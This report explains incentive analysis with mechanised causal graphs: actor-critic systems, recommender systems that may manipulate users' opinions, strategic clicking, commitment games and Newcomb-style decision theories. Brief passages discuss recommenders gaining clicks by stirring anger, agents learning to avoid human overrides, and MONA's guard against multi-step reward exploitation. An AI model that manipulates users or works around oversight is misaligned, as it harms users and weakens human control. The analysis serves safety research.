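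This example lacks exploration. Reinforcement learning systems usually try actions that currently look inferior, at least occasionally. Suppose the actor presses red one time in twenty. Red gives a reward of 1, so an estimate of −1 has a squared error of 4 each time, and the critic's average utility is −0.2. Changing the estimate to 1 raises that average to 0. The actor then prefers red, so the bad equilibrium disappears. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium served much the same purpose in the insurance game.

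Exploration also removes the critic's dependence on the actor in this example. As long as the actor sometimes presses each button, the critic's best estimates are (1, 0), regardless of how often the actor presses each one. The dependence returns if the critic must use a single number for both buttons. Its best estimate is then the average reward, which is 0.95 if the actor presses red 95 per cent of the time and 0.05 if it presses green that often.

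### One agent instead of two

Kenton and colleagues also describe the system with a coarser graph that has only one agent. This graph omits the critic's estimates and errors, leaving A → S → R, in which the system chooses A to raise R. The state and the reward are both on the path from the decision to the utility, so the criterion admits an instrumental control incentive on each, which is both the intuitive and the correct answer here.

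When the modeller leaves out Π_Q, the chain Θ_R → Π_Q → Π_A becomes a direct edge, Θ_R → Π_A. This coarser graph matches the experiments. The direct edge is terminal, like the one from the cheese to the mouse's rule, so the procedure labels A as a decision and R as its utility.

Merging the two parts while keeping all the variables gives a different result. A single agent with both decisions and both utilities would maximise the sum of Y and W, which is

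Q(A) − (R − Q(A))²

For a given reward, this is largest when the estimate is R + 0.5. The merged agent would press red, as the real system does, but it would rate red at 1.5 instead of 1 (own calculation), because it gains from overrating its own choices. The actual critic gains nothing from overrating them, because its utility depends only on its accuracy. To treat the system as one agent, a modeller has to redraw the boundary and also leave out the internal estimates.

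The coarser graph is accurate only while the critic keeps learning and the actor explores. If an engineer freezes the critic after training and somebody then swaps the rewards, the coarser graph predicts a switch to green, but the actor keeps pressing red. The graph also cannot represent the bad equilibrium, because a single agent that maximises the reward would never choose green. In a reply to readers of a summary he and his colleagues wrote of the work, Kenton said he expected the presence of an agent to survive this kind of simplification, but not the number of agents. He had no general results.

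### Deriving the two agents from a training algorithm

Kenton and colleagues state the two utilities without deriving them from a particular algorithm. In the master's thesis *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) starts from the update rules of a textbook actor-critic algorithm and asks which decisions and utilities the system would have once it converged.

In this algorithm, the critic estimates the value of each state, v(S), instead of the reward of each action. After every action, the algorithm computes how much better things went than the critic expected:

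δ = R + γ · v(S′) − v(S)

S′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. If δ is positive, the algorithm makes the action more likely and raises its estimate of the original state's value, and if δ is negative, it does the opposite. Suppose there is only one round, the two buttons give rewards of 1 and 0 as before, and v is 0.8 (my own numbers). Pressing red gives δ = 0.2, so the actor becomes more likely to press red and v rises. Learning stops when the actor always presses red and v is 1, because δ is then 0.

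Ånestrand concludes that the actor chooses actions to raise δ and the critic chooses estimates to bring δ towards 0. The diagram represents each as a separate decision-maker, and they share δ as a utility node but use it differently.

The mechanism edges differ from those in the earlier version. Every mechanism affects δ during training, so each has an edge into both decision rules. With v held at 1, swapping the rewards makes δ equal to −1 for red and 0 for green, so the actor learns to press green without help from the critic. In this version, drawing the critic as a chance node is fairly harmless when the question is about the actor's incentives. The action affects δ through both the reward and the next state, so the criterion still finds incentives on both. But drawing the actor as a chance node brings back Christiano's problem, because the critic's estimates enter δ without passing through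 the reward.

The algorithm can also get stuck, though in a different way. If the actor always presses green and v is 0, then δ is 0 and training stops. Pressing red would give δ = 1, so this is not an equilibrium, but a system that never presses red cannot learn that. Ånestrand concentrates on causal structure and does not prove that the algorithm converges. He also notes that the same system can appear to contain different numbers of agents, depending on which learned quantities the modeller treats as mechanisms and which as ordinary variables.

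### What an incentive for several agents would need

Kenton and colleagues say that, to be useful, a multi-agent incentive concept should capture the influence that the actor and the critic jointly have on the state and the reward in the actor-critic graph. Hammond and colleagues suggest that a modeller using such a concept could ask whether the game has any rational outcome in which a given agent has a given incentive on a variable.

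This wording covers games with several equilibria, where the choice between "any" and "every" matters. In the bad equilibrium, swapping the rewards changes the critic's estimates from (−1, 0) to (−1, 1), but the actor keeps pressing green. An observer who saw only this equilibrium could conclude that the reward has no effect on the system's behavior. However, the suggested question is still about one agent at a time, and in the actor-critic graph neither agent has the incentive on its own.

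Researchers do not seem to have agreed on a joint version since then. Mishra and colleagues come closest to the multi-agent setting. They use their interventions to evaluate and modify the incentives in a causal game so that the game meets a designer's specification. This helps a designer who already knows which behaviour to prevent, but it does not define when a group of agents has an incentive to control something.

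The single-decision criterion is still in use. *MONA* (2025) proposes training a system on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of each action, so that it has no reason to exploit its reward through a multi-step plan. The paper's main theorem about incentives applies the criterion to one action at a time. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives on all later states and rewards, whereas the MONA agent has them only on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval.

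Because a single-decision diagram has room for only one decision, the theorem treats the approval as something else. This is reasonable if the overseer's standards are fixed. But if the overseer learns what to approve by checking which past actions led to high rewards later (this report's example), the approval plays the critic's role and steers the system towards later rewards, even though no path in the diagram for a single action runs through those rewards.

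One possible joint criterion, built from the pieces already available, requires a directed path from any agent's decision through X to any agent's utility, but this is too broad. It works for the actor and the critic, because A → S → R → W passes through the state and the reward. But if a factory's smoke dirties a neighbour's washing and the neighbour decides when to hang it out, the criterion would also imply a joint incentive on the smoke, which is only a side effect of running the factory.

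A stricter candidate would also require the decision rule at the start of the path to respond to X's mechanism, directly or through other agents' rules. The actor meets this requirement because its rule responds to the reward through the critic's rule. The factory doesn't, because nothing about the smoke or the washing changes how much it produces. But the parking warden also meets it. Her patrols affect the driver's losses, and she patrols half as often when the council doubles the fine, because the driver's rule has changed. By this criterion she would have an incentive to control how much drivers lose, although she gains nothing from their losses. A satisfactory definition must distinguish an agent that another agent steers towards a goal, like the actor, from one that merely reacts to another agent's behaviour, like the warden.

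## A recommender system and its users

In the actor-critic system, drawing a decision as a chance node led to the wrong answer about incentives. An incentive analysis can also go wrong even when every node has the right type. Kenton and colleagues give an example that starts from Everitt and colleagues' proposal for a safer recommender system.

### A reward for predicted clicks

The system chooses which posts to show a user (D), and its designers reward it for clicks (U). The posts may change the user's original opinions (H1) into new ones (H2). The system receives only a model of the original opinions (M). Everitt and colleagues worry that such a system could get clicks by manipulating the user. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong feelings could raise the click rate.

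One proposal is to reward the recommender system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for the user's actual clicks.

```
Edges in both designs:         H1 → M → D     H1 → H2     D → H2     D → U
Reward for actual clicks:      H2 → U
Reward for predicted clicks:   M → U
```

When the reward depends on actual clicks, the path D → H2 → U runs through H2, the user's changed opinions. The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on H2, meaning that the system may gain by using posts to change the user's opinions. When the reward depends on predicted clicks, no arrow leaves H2, so the graph admits no such incentive. The system still gains from a high prediction, so it should still choose posts that suit the user.

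### How past users shape the predictions

The redesigned graph does not show where the predictions come from. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly train click predictors on data from past users, whose opinions may have changed as they read.

Suppose a session consists of ten posts, either all calm or all angry. The numbers in this example are invented. Users click on 30 per cent of calm posts, whatever their mood. They click on 20 per cent of the first five angry posts, but seeing those posts makes them angry, and they then click on 60 per cent of the other five. A calm session gets 3 clicks on average, and an angry one gets 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.

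A predictor trained on whole sessions learns these totals. A predictor trained on posts that users saw one at a time learns only how people react before their opinions change, so it predicts 2 clicks for an angry session. The table also shows what happens if users stop changing their opinions in response to angry posts and the platform retrains both predictors on new data.

| | Prediction for calm posts | Prediction for angry posts | System shows |
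|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole sessions | 3 | 4 | Angry posts |
| Trained on single posts | 3 | 2 | Calm posts |
| Whole sessions, users harder to sway | 3 | 2 | Calm posts |
| Single posts, users harder to sway | 3 | 2 | Calm posts |

When the predictor is trained on whole sessions, the system stops showing angry posts once they no longer make people angry. Its decision rule therefore responds to how posts change opinions, along the path Θ_H2 → Θ_U → Π_D. The way users' opinions react to posts affects the click data, the data determine how the predictor scores posts, and the system chooses the posts with the highest score. There is no direct edge from Θ_H2 to Π_D, so if an engineer froze the predictor, the system would keep showing angry posts to users who had become harder to sway.

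The same ordinary graph fits both predictors, because each calculates its prediction from the posts and M alone. Changing the current user's opinions after the posts had appeared would change neither prediction, so the graph correctly has no arrow H2 → U. Past users affected the predictor trained on whole sessions, but the ordinary graph leaves them out. A mechanism edge represents their influence instead, as one did for the bandit algorithm's first round.

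Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They wrote that the prediction must reflect whether the original user would click, without the effect of earlier posts on that user's opinions, and suggested training on posts offered individually. Kenton and colleagues' correction therefore applies more to the graph than to the proposal, because the text describes this safeguard but the graph would be the same without it.

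*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the intended reading into a training objective. Each action is scored as if the user's opinions had developed as they would under a default action. If the default is to show calm posts, the user's opinions stay as they were, so angry posts score 2 and the system shows calm ones. But the result depends on the default. If the default is to show angry posts, the user is assumed to become angry halfway through whatever the system does, and angry posts score 4 against 3 for calm ones (own calculation).

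Farquhar and colleagues note two further limits. Experiments cannot identify the quantities that the objective needs, except for effects within a single time step, so a designer has to make additional assumptions. The system may still change opinions as a side effect. If users clicked on 40 per cent of angry posts from the outset (a figure chosen here for illustration), the system would show angry posts under either default, and its users would become angry even though it gained nothing from their anger.

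Some field evidence suggests that recommenders learn from changes in user behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary content-moderation campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from this, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. The paper attributes the lasting change to the recommender partly because the mix of categories in users' feeds shifted. But a fixed rule that takes a person's history as input would also produce a lasting change in that person's feed, without any retraining. A clearer sign of a mechanism edge would be a change in the feeds of people the campaign never reached.

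### When the ordinary graph is enough

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a modeller can trust incentive analysis on the ordinary graph only if no mechanism of a non-decision variable has an incoming mechanism edge. When the predictor is trained on whole sessions, the edge Θ_H2 → Θ_U breaks this condition. They consider the condition reasonable in many cases, since modellers often assume that mechanisms are independent. But it is hard to meet when a component of the system learns from people's behaviour, unless the modeller draws that learning as a decision.

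One of the paper's theorems explains the condition. A modeller can convert a mechanised graph into an ordinary diagram with labelled nodes, then rebuild the mechanised graph from that diagram. Rebuilding adds mechanism edges only into decision rules, because the diagram has no information about any others. Under the paper's assumptions, this recovers the original graph if every mechanism with an incoming edge also has an incoming terminal edge, which only decision rules can have. In the recommender example, rebuilding restores Θ_U → Π_D but not Θ_H2 → Θ_U.

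Here, unlike in the actor-critic diagram, the experiments for finding agents would confirm the existing labels. Θ_U responds to Θ_H2, but U has no children, so cutting U off from its children changes nothing and Θ_U still responds. The edge from Θ_H2 to Θ_U is therefore not terminal, and U is not a decision. Nobody chooses the predicted number of clicks for a given post, although the mechanism that sets it responds to users. The clockwork toy that rolled towards the heavy cheese box was a similar case.

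A modeller can turn this problem into the earlier one by adding the predictor's estimates, the actual clicks and the prediction error to the graph. The estimates are then a decision of the training process, which has accuracy as its utility, and the predictor corresponds to the critic. The chain becomes Θ_H2 → Π_Q → Π_D, where Q is the list of estimates, and only decision mechanisms have incoming edges. However, the graph now has two agents, so the single-agent criterion no longer applies.

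The condition is stricter than necessary for some questions. If the designers had recalibrated the model M for a new group of users, and the resulting edge into Θ_M were the only one that violated the condition, the conclusion about H2 would still hold.

The path from Θ_H2 to Π_D can also exist when the system is not steering users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues interpret the path as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way, since it adapts to how its recommendations affect them. But suppose the evening news makes users angry halfway through every session, whatever they have been reading (own example). The predictions are still 3 and 4, the system still shows angry posts, and it would stop if the news no longer had this effect. The path therefore exists, although the system is only following opinions that people formed elsewhere. To find out whether the system is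 steering opinions, an experimenter has to change only the effect of the posts on opinions, as in the table.

### Do users choose their clicks?

The analysis so far treats the user, who reads posts, changes opinions and clicks, as a chance variable. Recommendation algorithms typically rely on a similar assumption, that a user's reaction depends on the recommended item and not on the algorithm that chose it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built.

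They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay songs. The player chose the songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations. Only the instructions varied, in two ways:

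- **Consequences.** Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. The others believed that the study was about the musical taste of the general population.
- **The algorithm.** Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. A third group received no information about it.

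Participants who thought that likes mattered most gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes than those who had no information, and participants who thought that listening time mattered most gave 3.0 fewer. The two groups averaged 11.7 and 6.4 respectively, a difference of 83 per cent. (The paper rounds this to 80 per cent in its text but gives 1.9 times as many in its abstract.) People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who did not. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and clicked controls such as pause 6.9 more times.

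Other results were weaker. Information about the algorithm had no significant effect on average listening time or quick skips. The variation in listening time between songs changed in the expected direction, but the change was not significant after Cen and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

They also found no significant interaction between the two kinds of instruction, which surprised them. If people use likes to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should matter most to those who expect recommendations. Under Kenton and colleagues' test for a decision, a purposeful response should disappear when the action no longer has consequences. But the experiment did not remove all consequences, because the participants who expected no recommendations still thought their likes would help the researchers learn what people enjoy. These participants may also have brought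 habits from other music services, as Cen and colleagues suggest.

Another possible explanation is that participants did what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that behaviour also changed in ways the instructions never mentioned. People who heard about listening time gave fewer likes, and people who expected recommendations used the other controls more. The drop in likes does not rule out this explanation, because people who were concentrating on listening time may have neglected likes.

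The comparison between people who did and did not expect recommendations is stronger evidence, because it varied the consequences of clicking without explaining how the algorithm worked. The effect on likes was also larger among people who used music services more than once a week (4.7, compared with 1.5 among less frequent users), and these people probably have more to gain from good recommendations. The corresponding differences for skips and other clicks were not significant at the 5 per cent level.

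The study has other limits. It covers only music, and real platforms rarely explain their algorithms, so users have to work out the rules from experience. It measures average effects, which do not show how many people acted strategically, and it does not test whether acting strategically gets them better recommendations.

A survey at the end asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. About 47 per cent of the answers described clearly strategic behaviour on real platforms. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points.

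Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and later studies rely largely on self-reports. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) examines how users give feedback to shape their recommendations. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) asks people and simulated copies of them about such behaviour. In a survey of 100 users, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) found that most try to shape their own recommendations, and that 32 had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided them, to influence other people's feeds. Some wanted to help small creators, and others avoided content they considered harmful so that fewer people would see it. For these users, a utility node that covers only their own feed would omit part of their reason for clicking.

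### The click as a decision

If the graph represents clicks as decisions, it also needs a utility for the user. In a small example, a listener with taste T hears a song S and decides whether to click "like" (C). The recommender sees the song and the click and chooses later songs (L).

```
Chance nodes:        T     S
Decision nodes:      C (listener)     L (recommender)
Information edges:   T, S → C     S, C → L
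Edges to utilities:  T, S, L → V (listener)     T, L → R (recommender)
```

Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that the listener enjoys an occasional pop song. If she presses the like button for one, the recommender plays nothing but pop, which is worth 4 to her. A session without the like is worth 6, so she never presses the button for a pop song. The platform then announces a new recommender that responds to a like by adding a few pop songs to the mix. This is worth 7 to her, and a session without the like is still worth 6, so she now presses the button.

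A modeller who draws C as a chance node with the old frequencies predicts that the listener will never like a pop song and that her utility will stay at 6. The records also suggest that she dislikes pop. If the platform doesn't tell her about the change, the prediction about pop songs is right, at least until she notices. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the instructions changed people's behaviour although the songs stayed random. The listener's rule depends on what she believes about the recommender, and those beliefs can change even if the recommender doesn't.

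The two decision rules form a cycle, Π_L → Π_C → Π_L, as in the job-market game, but here the signal is a like instead of a degree. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* describes an earlier model of this kind, in which users choose what to consume during a "cold start" phase so that the system learns their preferences. As in other signalling games, communication can fail. If the recommender ignores likes, the listener may as well press the button at random, and if she does, the recommender has no reason to use likes.

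Cen and colleagues compare strategic users with naive ones, who react to each item in whatever way maximizes their immediate enjoyment. A naive user is still an agent, but their rule for reacting to items does not depend on the algorithm. A modeller studying a change to the algorithm can therefore draw a naive user's click as a chance node, provided that its parents include the user's taste and the recommended item.

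A platform can also misread its own tests when its users are strategic. Cen and colleagues warn that a new algorithm may get more clicks because users like its suggestions less and are trying to correct it.

Strategic clicking also affects the safer recommender. A predictor trained on single posts avoids the effects of changing opinions, but the users in its training data still decide what to click on. They might avoid clicking on angry posts because they expect the system to send them more of those posts. If the platform then promises not to, they may start clicking on angry posts. Retraining then changes the predictions, which changes the system's rule. This adds the chain Π_D → Π_C → Θ_U → Π_D, where C is now a click on a post. The redesigned graph has no node for such clicks.

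### A policy drawn as an ordinary variable

Drawing a mechanism as an ordinary variable can also cause confusion. Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose actions a human can override, and drew the agent's policy as a decision node with an information edge from the way the human modifies actions. Kenton and colleagues object that a reader could take this to mean that the agent observes the modification before it acts. In their version, the agent observes only the state of the environment, its decision D leads to a possibly overridden action X, and the mechanism edge Θ_X → Π_D shows that the agent's rule adapts to the way overriding works. For example, if an editor regularly replaces a recommender's angry posts, the recommender may learn during training to choose other posts (own example). If the editor replaces posts only on one afternoon after training has ended, the recommender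 carries on as before, but a reader of the diagram with the information edge would expect it to respond that afternoon.

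## Agents who respond to one another's decision rules

A recommender that learns to work around its editor adapts its decision rule to its surroundings. Other agents can also respond to an agent's rule if they know it. The agent may then gain from having one rule instead of another, even if its actual choice doesn't benefit it.

### A utility that the choice does not affect

Kenton and colleagues describe a game between a red agent, which makes decision A, and a blue agent, which makes decision B. Red's choice affects only blue's utility, and red's utility depends on blue's choice. In a version with numbers added for this report, each agent plays 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. Blue gets 1 if the choices match, and red gets 1 if blue plays 1.

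```
Original edges:    A → U_blue     B → U_blue     B → U_red
Mechanism edges:   Π_A → Π_B      Θ_U_blue → Π_B (terminal)
```

If red takes blue's rule as given, red gets the same payoff from either option, so every rule is a best response. Blue plays 1 if red plays 1 more than half the time, and 0 if red plays 1 less than half the time. The game therefore has some equilibria in which red's payoff is 1 and others in which it is 0.

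Now suppose that blue learns red's rule before choosing its own. Red's rule then affects red's utility along the path Π_A → Π_B → B → U_red, although no path leads from A to U_red. Red gets 1 by committing to play 1, and 0 by committing to play 0.

The procedure for finding agents does not identify red as an agent, because no change gives red a reason to switch as long as red takes blue's rule as given. The procedure therefore labels A and U_red as chance variables. The chance node still predicts A correctly for a red agent that takes blue's rule as given, but not for one that commits. If blue began to gain from mismatching red, a red agent that commits would switch to playing 0 so that blue would still play 1. The chance node would wrongly predict that red still plays 1 and gets 0.

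Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use the influence their own decision rules have on other agents, and how to extend the procedure to those agents. One obstacle is that the procedure holds blue's rule fixed while testing whether red's rule responds to red's payoffs. A red agent that knows this has nothing to gain from either option, so an experimenter would have to let blue's rule respond to red's during the test.

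### Commitment

Keeping its commitment costs red nothing. Other commitments are harder to keep. Mishra and colleagues borrow a game in which a leader can commit to a rule before a follower chooses. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets 1 more from top than from bottom, whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the leader therefore plays top, the follower plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows it, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3.

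The leader can do better still by committing to a random rule. If it plays top with probability p, the follower expects p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so it prefers right as long as p is below 2/3. Playing top with probability 1/2 therefore gives the leader an expected 3.5. At p = 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and if it still plays right, the leader expects about 3.67, the most it can get from any commitment.

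Mishra and colleagues represent commitment as an intervention on the leader's decision rule, which removes all mechanism edges into that rule. The follower then faces a single-agent problem. To predict the follower, a modeler can draw the leader's choice as a chance node with the announced rule, because the leader can no longer respond to the follower's decision rule.

The commitment helps the leader only if the follower knows about it. If the leader secretly commits to bottom, the follower still plays left. Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff in this case as 2, but by their own table it is 1, so the leader does worse with a secret commitment than with none.

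Something also has to enforce the commitment, because once the follower has settled on right, the leader would get 4 by switching to top. Philosophers have long argued about whether a rational agent should resist this kind of temptation when nothing forces it to.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right in 99 per cent of past cases has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

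MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the person's choice as D, the prediction as P and the money as U. A mechanism edge runs from Π_D to Θ_P because the prediction depends on how the person makes decisions. The person can use this graph to compare acts or to compare rules:

```
Edges in both readings:             Π_D → Θ_P → P → U     D → U
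Compare acts, do(D = d):            the edge Π_D → D disappears
Compare rules, do(Π_D = π):         the edge Π_D → D remains
```

Setting D directly does not change the prediction. If the million is in the box with probability m, the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000 × m, and that of taking both is $1,000 more, whatever the value of m.

Setting Π_D changes both the choice and the prediction. The rule of taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the rule of taking two has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time (own calculation).

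The predictor resembles the blue agent, which tries to match red, and the person resembles the leader who commits to bottom. The person gains by having a known rule of taking one box, but once the predictor has made its prediction, taking both boxes yields another $1,000.

Holding the parking patrols fixed was a mistake because the warden could still respond to the new fine. The predictor has already acted, so holding the prediction fixed does not repeat that mistake. A causal decision theorist, who recommends the act with the best effects, can draw the edge Π_D → Θ_P and agree that people who take one box get rich. The same theorist will advise anyone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction to do so. The disagreement is about what to do after the prediction. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defends taking one box, but it accepts that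 any version of causal decision theory in which the act has no causal effect on the prediction will recommend taking both boxes.

### Three ways to calculate expected utility

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the main decision theories by the quantity that each one maximises. Here, obs stands for what the agent has observed:

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
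| Evidential | E[U given D = d, obs] | The act that would be the best news |
| Causal | E[U given do(D = d), obs] | The act with the best effects |
| Functional | E[U given do(Π_D = π)] | The best output for every instance of its decision function |

An evidential decision theorist treats the act as an observation. Taking one box is evidence of a one-box rule, which is evidence that the predictor put the million in the box. The best argument for this view is that evidential agents almost always get the million in Newcomb's problem, and causal agents almost never do. The theory also requires the least information, because an agent can apply it just by watching similar people face the same boxes and recording how much the one-boxers and two-boxers received.

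A causal decision theorist replies that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and that it would be bizarre to choose an act for anything other than its effects. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever was inside. On this view, if causal agents end up poorer, it is because the predictor rewards irrational people. To estimate the effects of each act, an outsider would have to assign acts to people at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. In such a trial, people told to take one box would find the million no more often than people told to take both.

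The case for functional decision theory is strongest when both boxes are transparent. In this variant, the predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the person will take only that box on seeing it full. Evidential agents can see whether the million is there, so their choice gives them no further evidence about it, and they take both boxes, as causal agents do. The predictor expects this, so both kinds of agent usually find the second box empty and win $11,000 on average. Either kind would choose to commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 whenever it saw the million, since this would raise its average winnings to $990,010. A functional agent follows the rule it would have committed to, so it wins the same amount on average without a commitment, but it has to leave $1,000 that it can see and could safely take.

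MacDermott and colleagues trace this behaviour to a combination of two changes. The agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and it ignores what it has observed when it calculates the rule's value. They call this updatelessness. Choosing a rule is not enough, because an agent that first takes account of the full box will pick a rule of taking both. They then combine updatelessness with each way of calculating expected utility, which gives six theories. The last column refers to a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents:

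| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Functional, but with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

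A serious weakness of functional decision theory is that it relies on knowing what would happen if a decision function gave a different output everywhere, which would change a logical fact rather than a physical one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to find this out by observation or experiment. They think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute. It gives the same answers in the table, needs only ordinary evidence, and seems to differ only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

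The variant with transparent boxes would be badly defined if the predictor tried to predict the act. A person could follow the rule of taking one box only when the million is missing, which would make every prediction wrong. In the graph, the prediction and the act would depend on each other, forming a cycle among the original variables. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the cycle by requiring accurate predictions to depend on the decision rule. Predicting what the person would do on seeing a full box means predicting one part of that rule.

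### Whether choosing is intervening

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that the two older camps were partly misunderstanding each other. The dispute depends on whether the agent conditions on an event or on an intervention that brings the event about. As Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, summarises their view, agents who follow the same norm of maximising conditional expected utility will take both boxes if they see themselves as intervening and one box if they don't.

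The disagreement is then about whether the person choosing should see the choice as an intervention. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that seeing it this way can justify taking two boxes. An intervention comes from outside the system, so it should be independent of the prediction. But the person should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever they decide, including any last-minute change of mind.

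Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that even a true intervention can be evidence about things it doesn't affect if the agent already has evidence about something downstream of it. Suppose a reliable source tells the person that they will go home with either exactly $1,000,000 or exactly $1,000 (own example). The winnings are a collider between the choice and the prediction, so knowing about them makes the two dependent. The opaque box must be full if the person takes only that box, and empty if they take both.

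### Spohn's reflexive graphs

Wolfgang Spohn defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for decades. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theory recommends taking only one. He had come to find the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality "self-pitying".

Spohn separates the act, D, from the decision situation that causes it, D*, which comprises the person's beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to. He calls a graph that includes D* reflexive. He illustrates the idea with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka invented in 1983. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the person actually drinks the toxin.

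A person who leaves the decision until noon will have no reason to drink. They know this in advance, so they cannot form the intention and they get nothing. A person who settles the question before midnight and refuses to reopen it gets the money, and then drinks. In this case D* is a common cause of the scanner's reading and the drinking. Spohn claims that Newcomb's problem can have the same structure:

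```
Eells's graph:      X → D* → D → U     X → P → U
Spohn's graph:      D* → D → U         D* → P → U
```

Ellery Eells had explained the predictor's success with an unknown factor, X, that influences both the decision and the prediction. In his graph, people who know their own state of mind learn nothing more about X from their decision, so they should take both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision influences the prediction, and the best decision is to take one box.

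Spohn then removes D* to recover an ordinary decision graph. The act and the prediction are still correlated, so he draws an arrow D → P. The arrow points backwards in time, but it represents the removed common cause, not backward causation. He draws it from D to P because his decision graphs delete all arrows into acts, which would remove an arrow from P to D.

Spohn doesn't recommend acting on correlations in general. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone with the desire may as well smoke, since abstaining won't remove the gene. If the desire itself caused cancer, a rational person would try not to have the desire, and so would not smoke.

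Spohn's account fits the toxin puzzle better than Newcomb's problem. This is because the scientist in the toxin puzzle explicitly asks for an early decision, while the person facing Newcomb's boxes may have only just heard about them. Spohn answers that people can be committed without having thought about the matter, just as they can believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

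A critic can further argue that if the person can still reconsider at the boxes, the real decision comes after the prediction and taking both boxes is better, and that if they can't, there is nothing left to advise them about. Under Spohn's definition of a decision, agents who expect to decide again about the same act have not yet decided. A causal decision theorist can accept this definition and still deny that the person at the boxes had decided earlier.

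In another reply, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, Poellinger (2013) accepts Spohn's conclusion that the agent should take only one box, but not his argument for it. Poellinger instead adds non-causal knowledge to a causal model, and claims that this approach is more intuitive and closer to Nozick's story.

In Spohn's graph, D* plays much the same role as Π_D in the mechanised graph, since it affects both the act and the prediction. Updateless causal decision theory reaches the same conclusion as Spohn by treating the rule as what the agent chooses. MacDermott and colleagues instead see a similarity between Spohn's approach and functional decision theory with updating, in which choosing an act has a logical effect on the rule behind it. Spohn needs no logical effects, because D* comes before both the act and the prediction.

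### Twins in a prisoner's dilemma

A predictor's model of a person influences only the prediction. A twin also makes a choice of its own. Suppose two agents with identical source code play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (one year each if both cooperate, two if both defect, none for a lone defector and five for the other). Each knows that the code will give both of them the same rule. MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs, in which S is the source code and Π_T is the twin's rule:

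```
Shared cause:                     S → Π_D     S → Π_T
Effect of one rule on the other:  Π_D → Π_T
```

If an engineer alters one agent's program after both are running, the other agent behaves as before. So in the ordinary physical sense, the rules share a cause and neither affects the other. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting, which saves the agent one year if the twin cooperates and three if the twin defects. Choosing a rule instead of an act makes no difference here, so the updateless version of the theory also recommends defecting, although it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

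An evidential agent cooperates without needing the second graph. Its own cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate, so it expects one year if it cooperates and two if it defects. But if the twin makes the same choice with probability r, the agent expects 5 − 4r years from cooperating and 2r from defecting, so cooperating is better only if r is above 5/6 (own calculation).

The second graph represents the reasoning of a functional agent, which regards its rule as the output of code that both agents run, so changing the output changes both rules. Spohn had already extended his reflexive account to justify cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in a 2003 paper on what he calls dependency equilibria.

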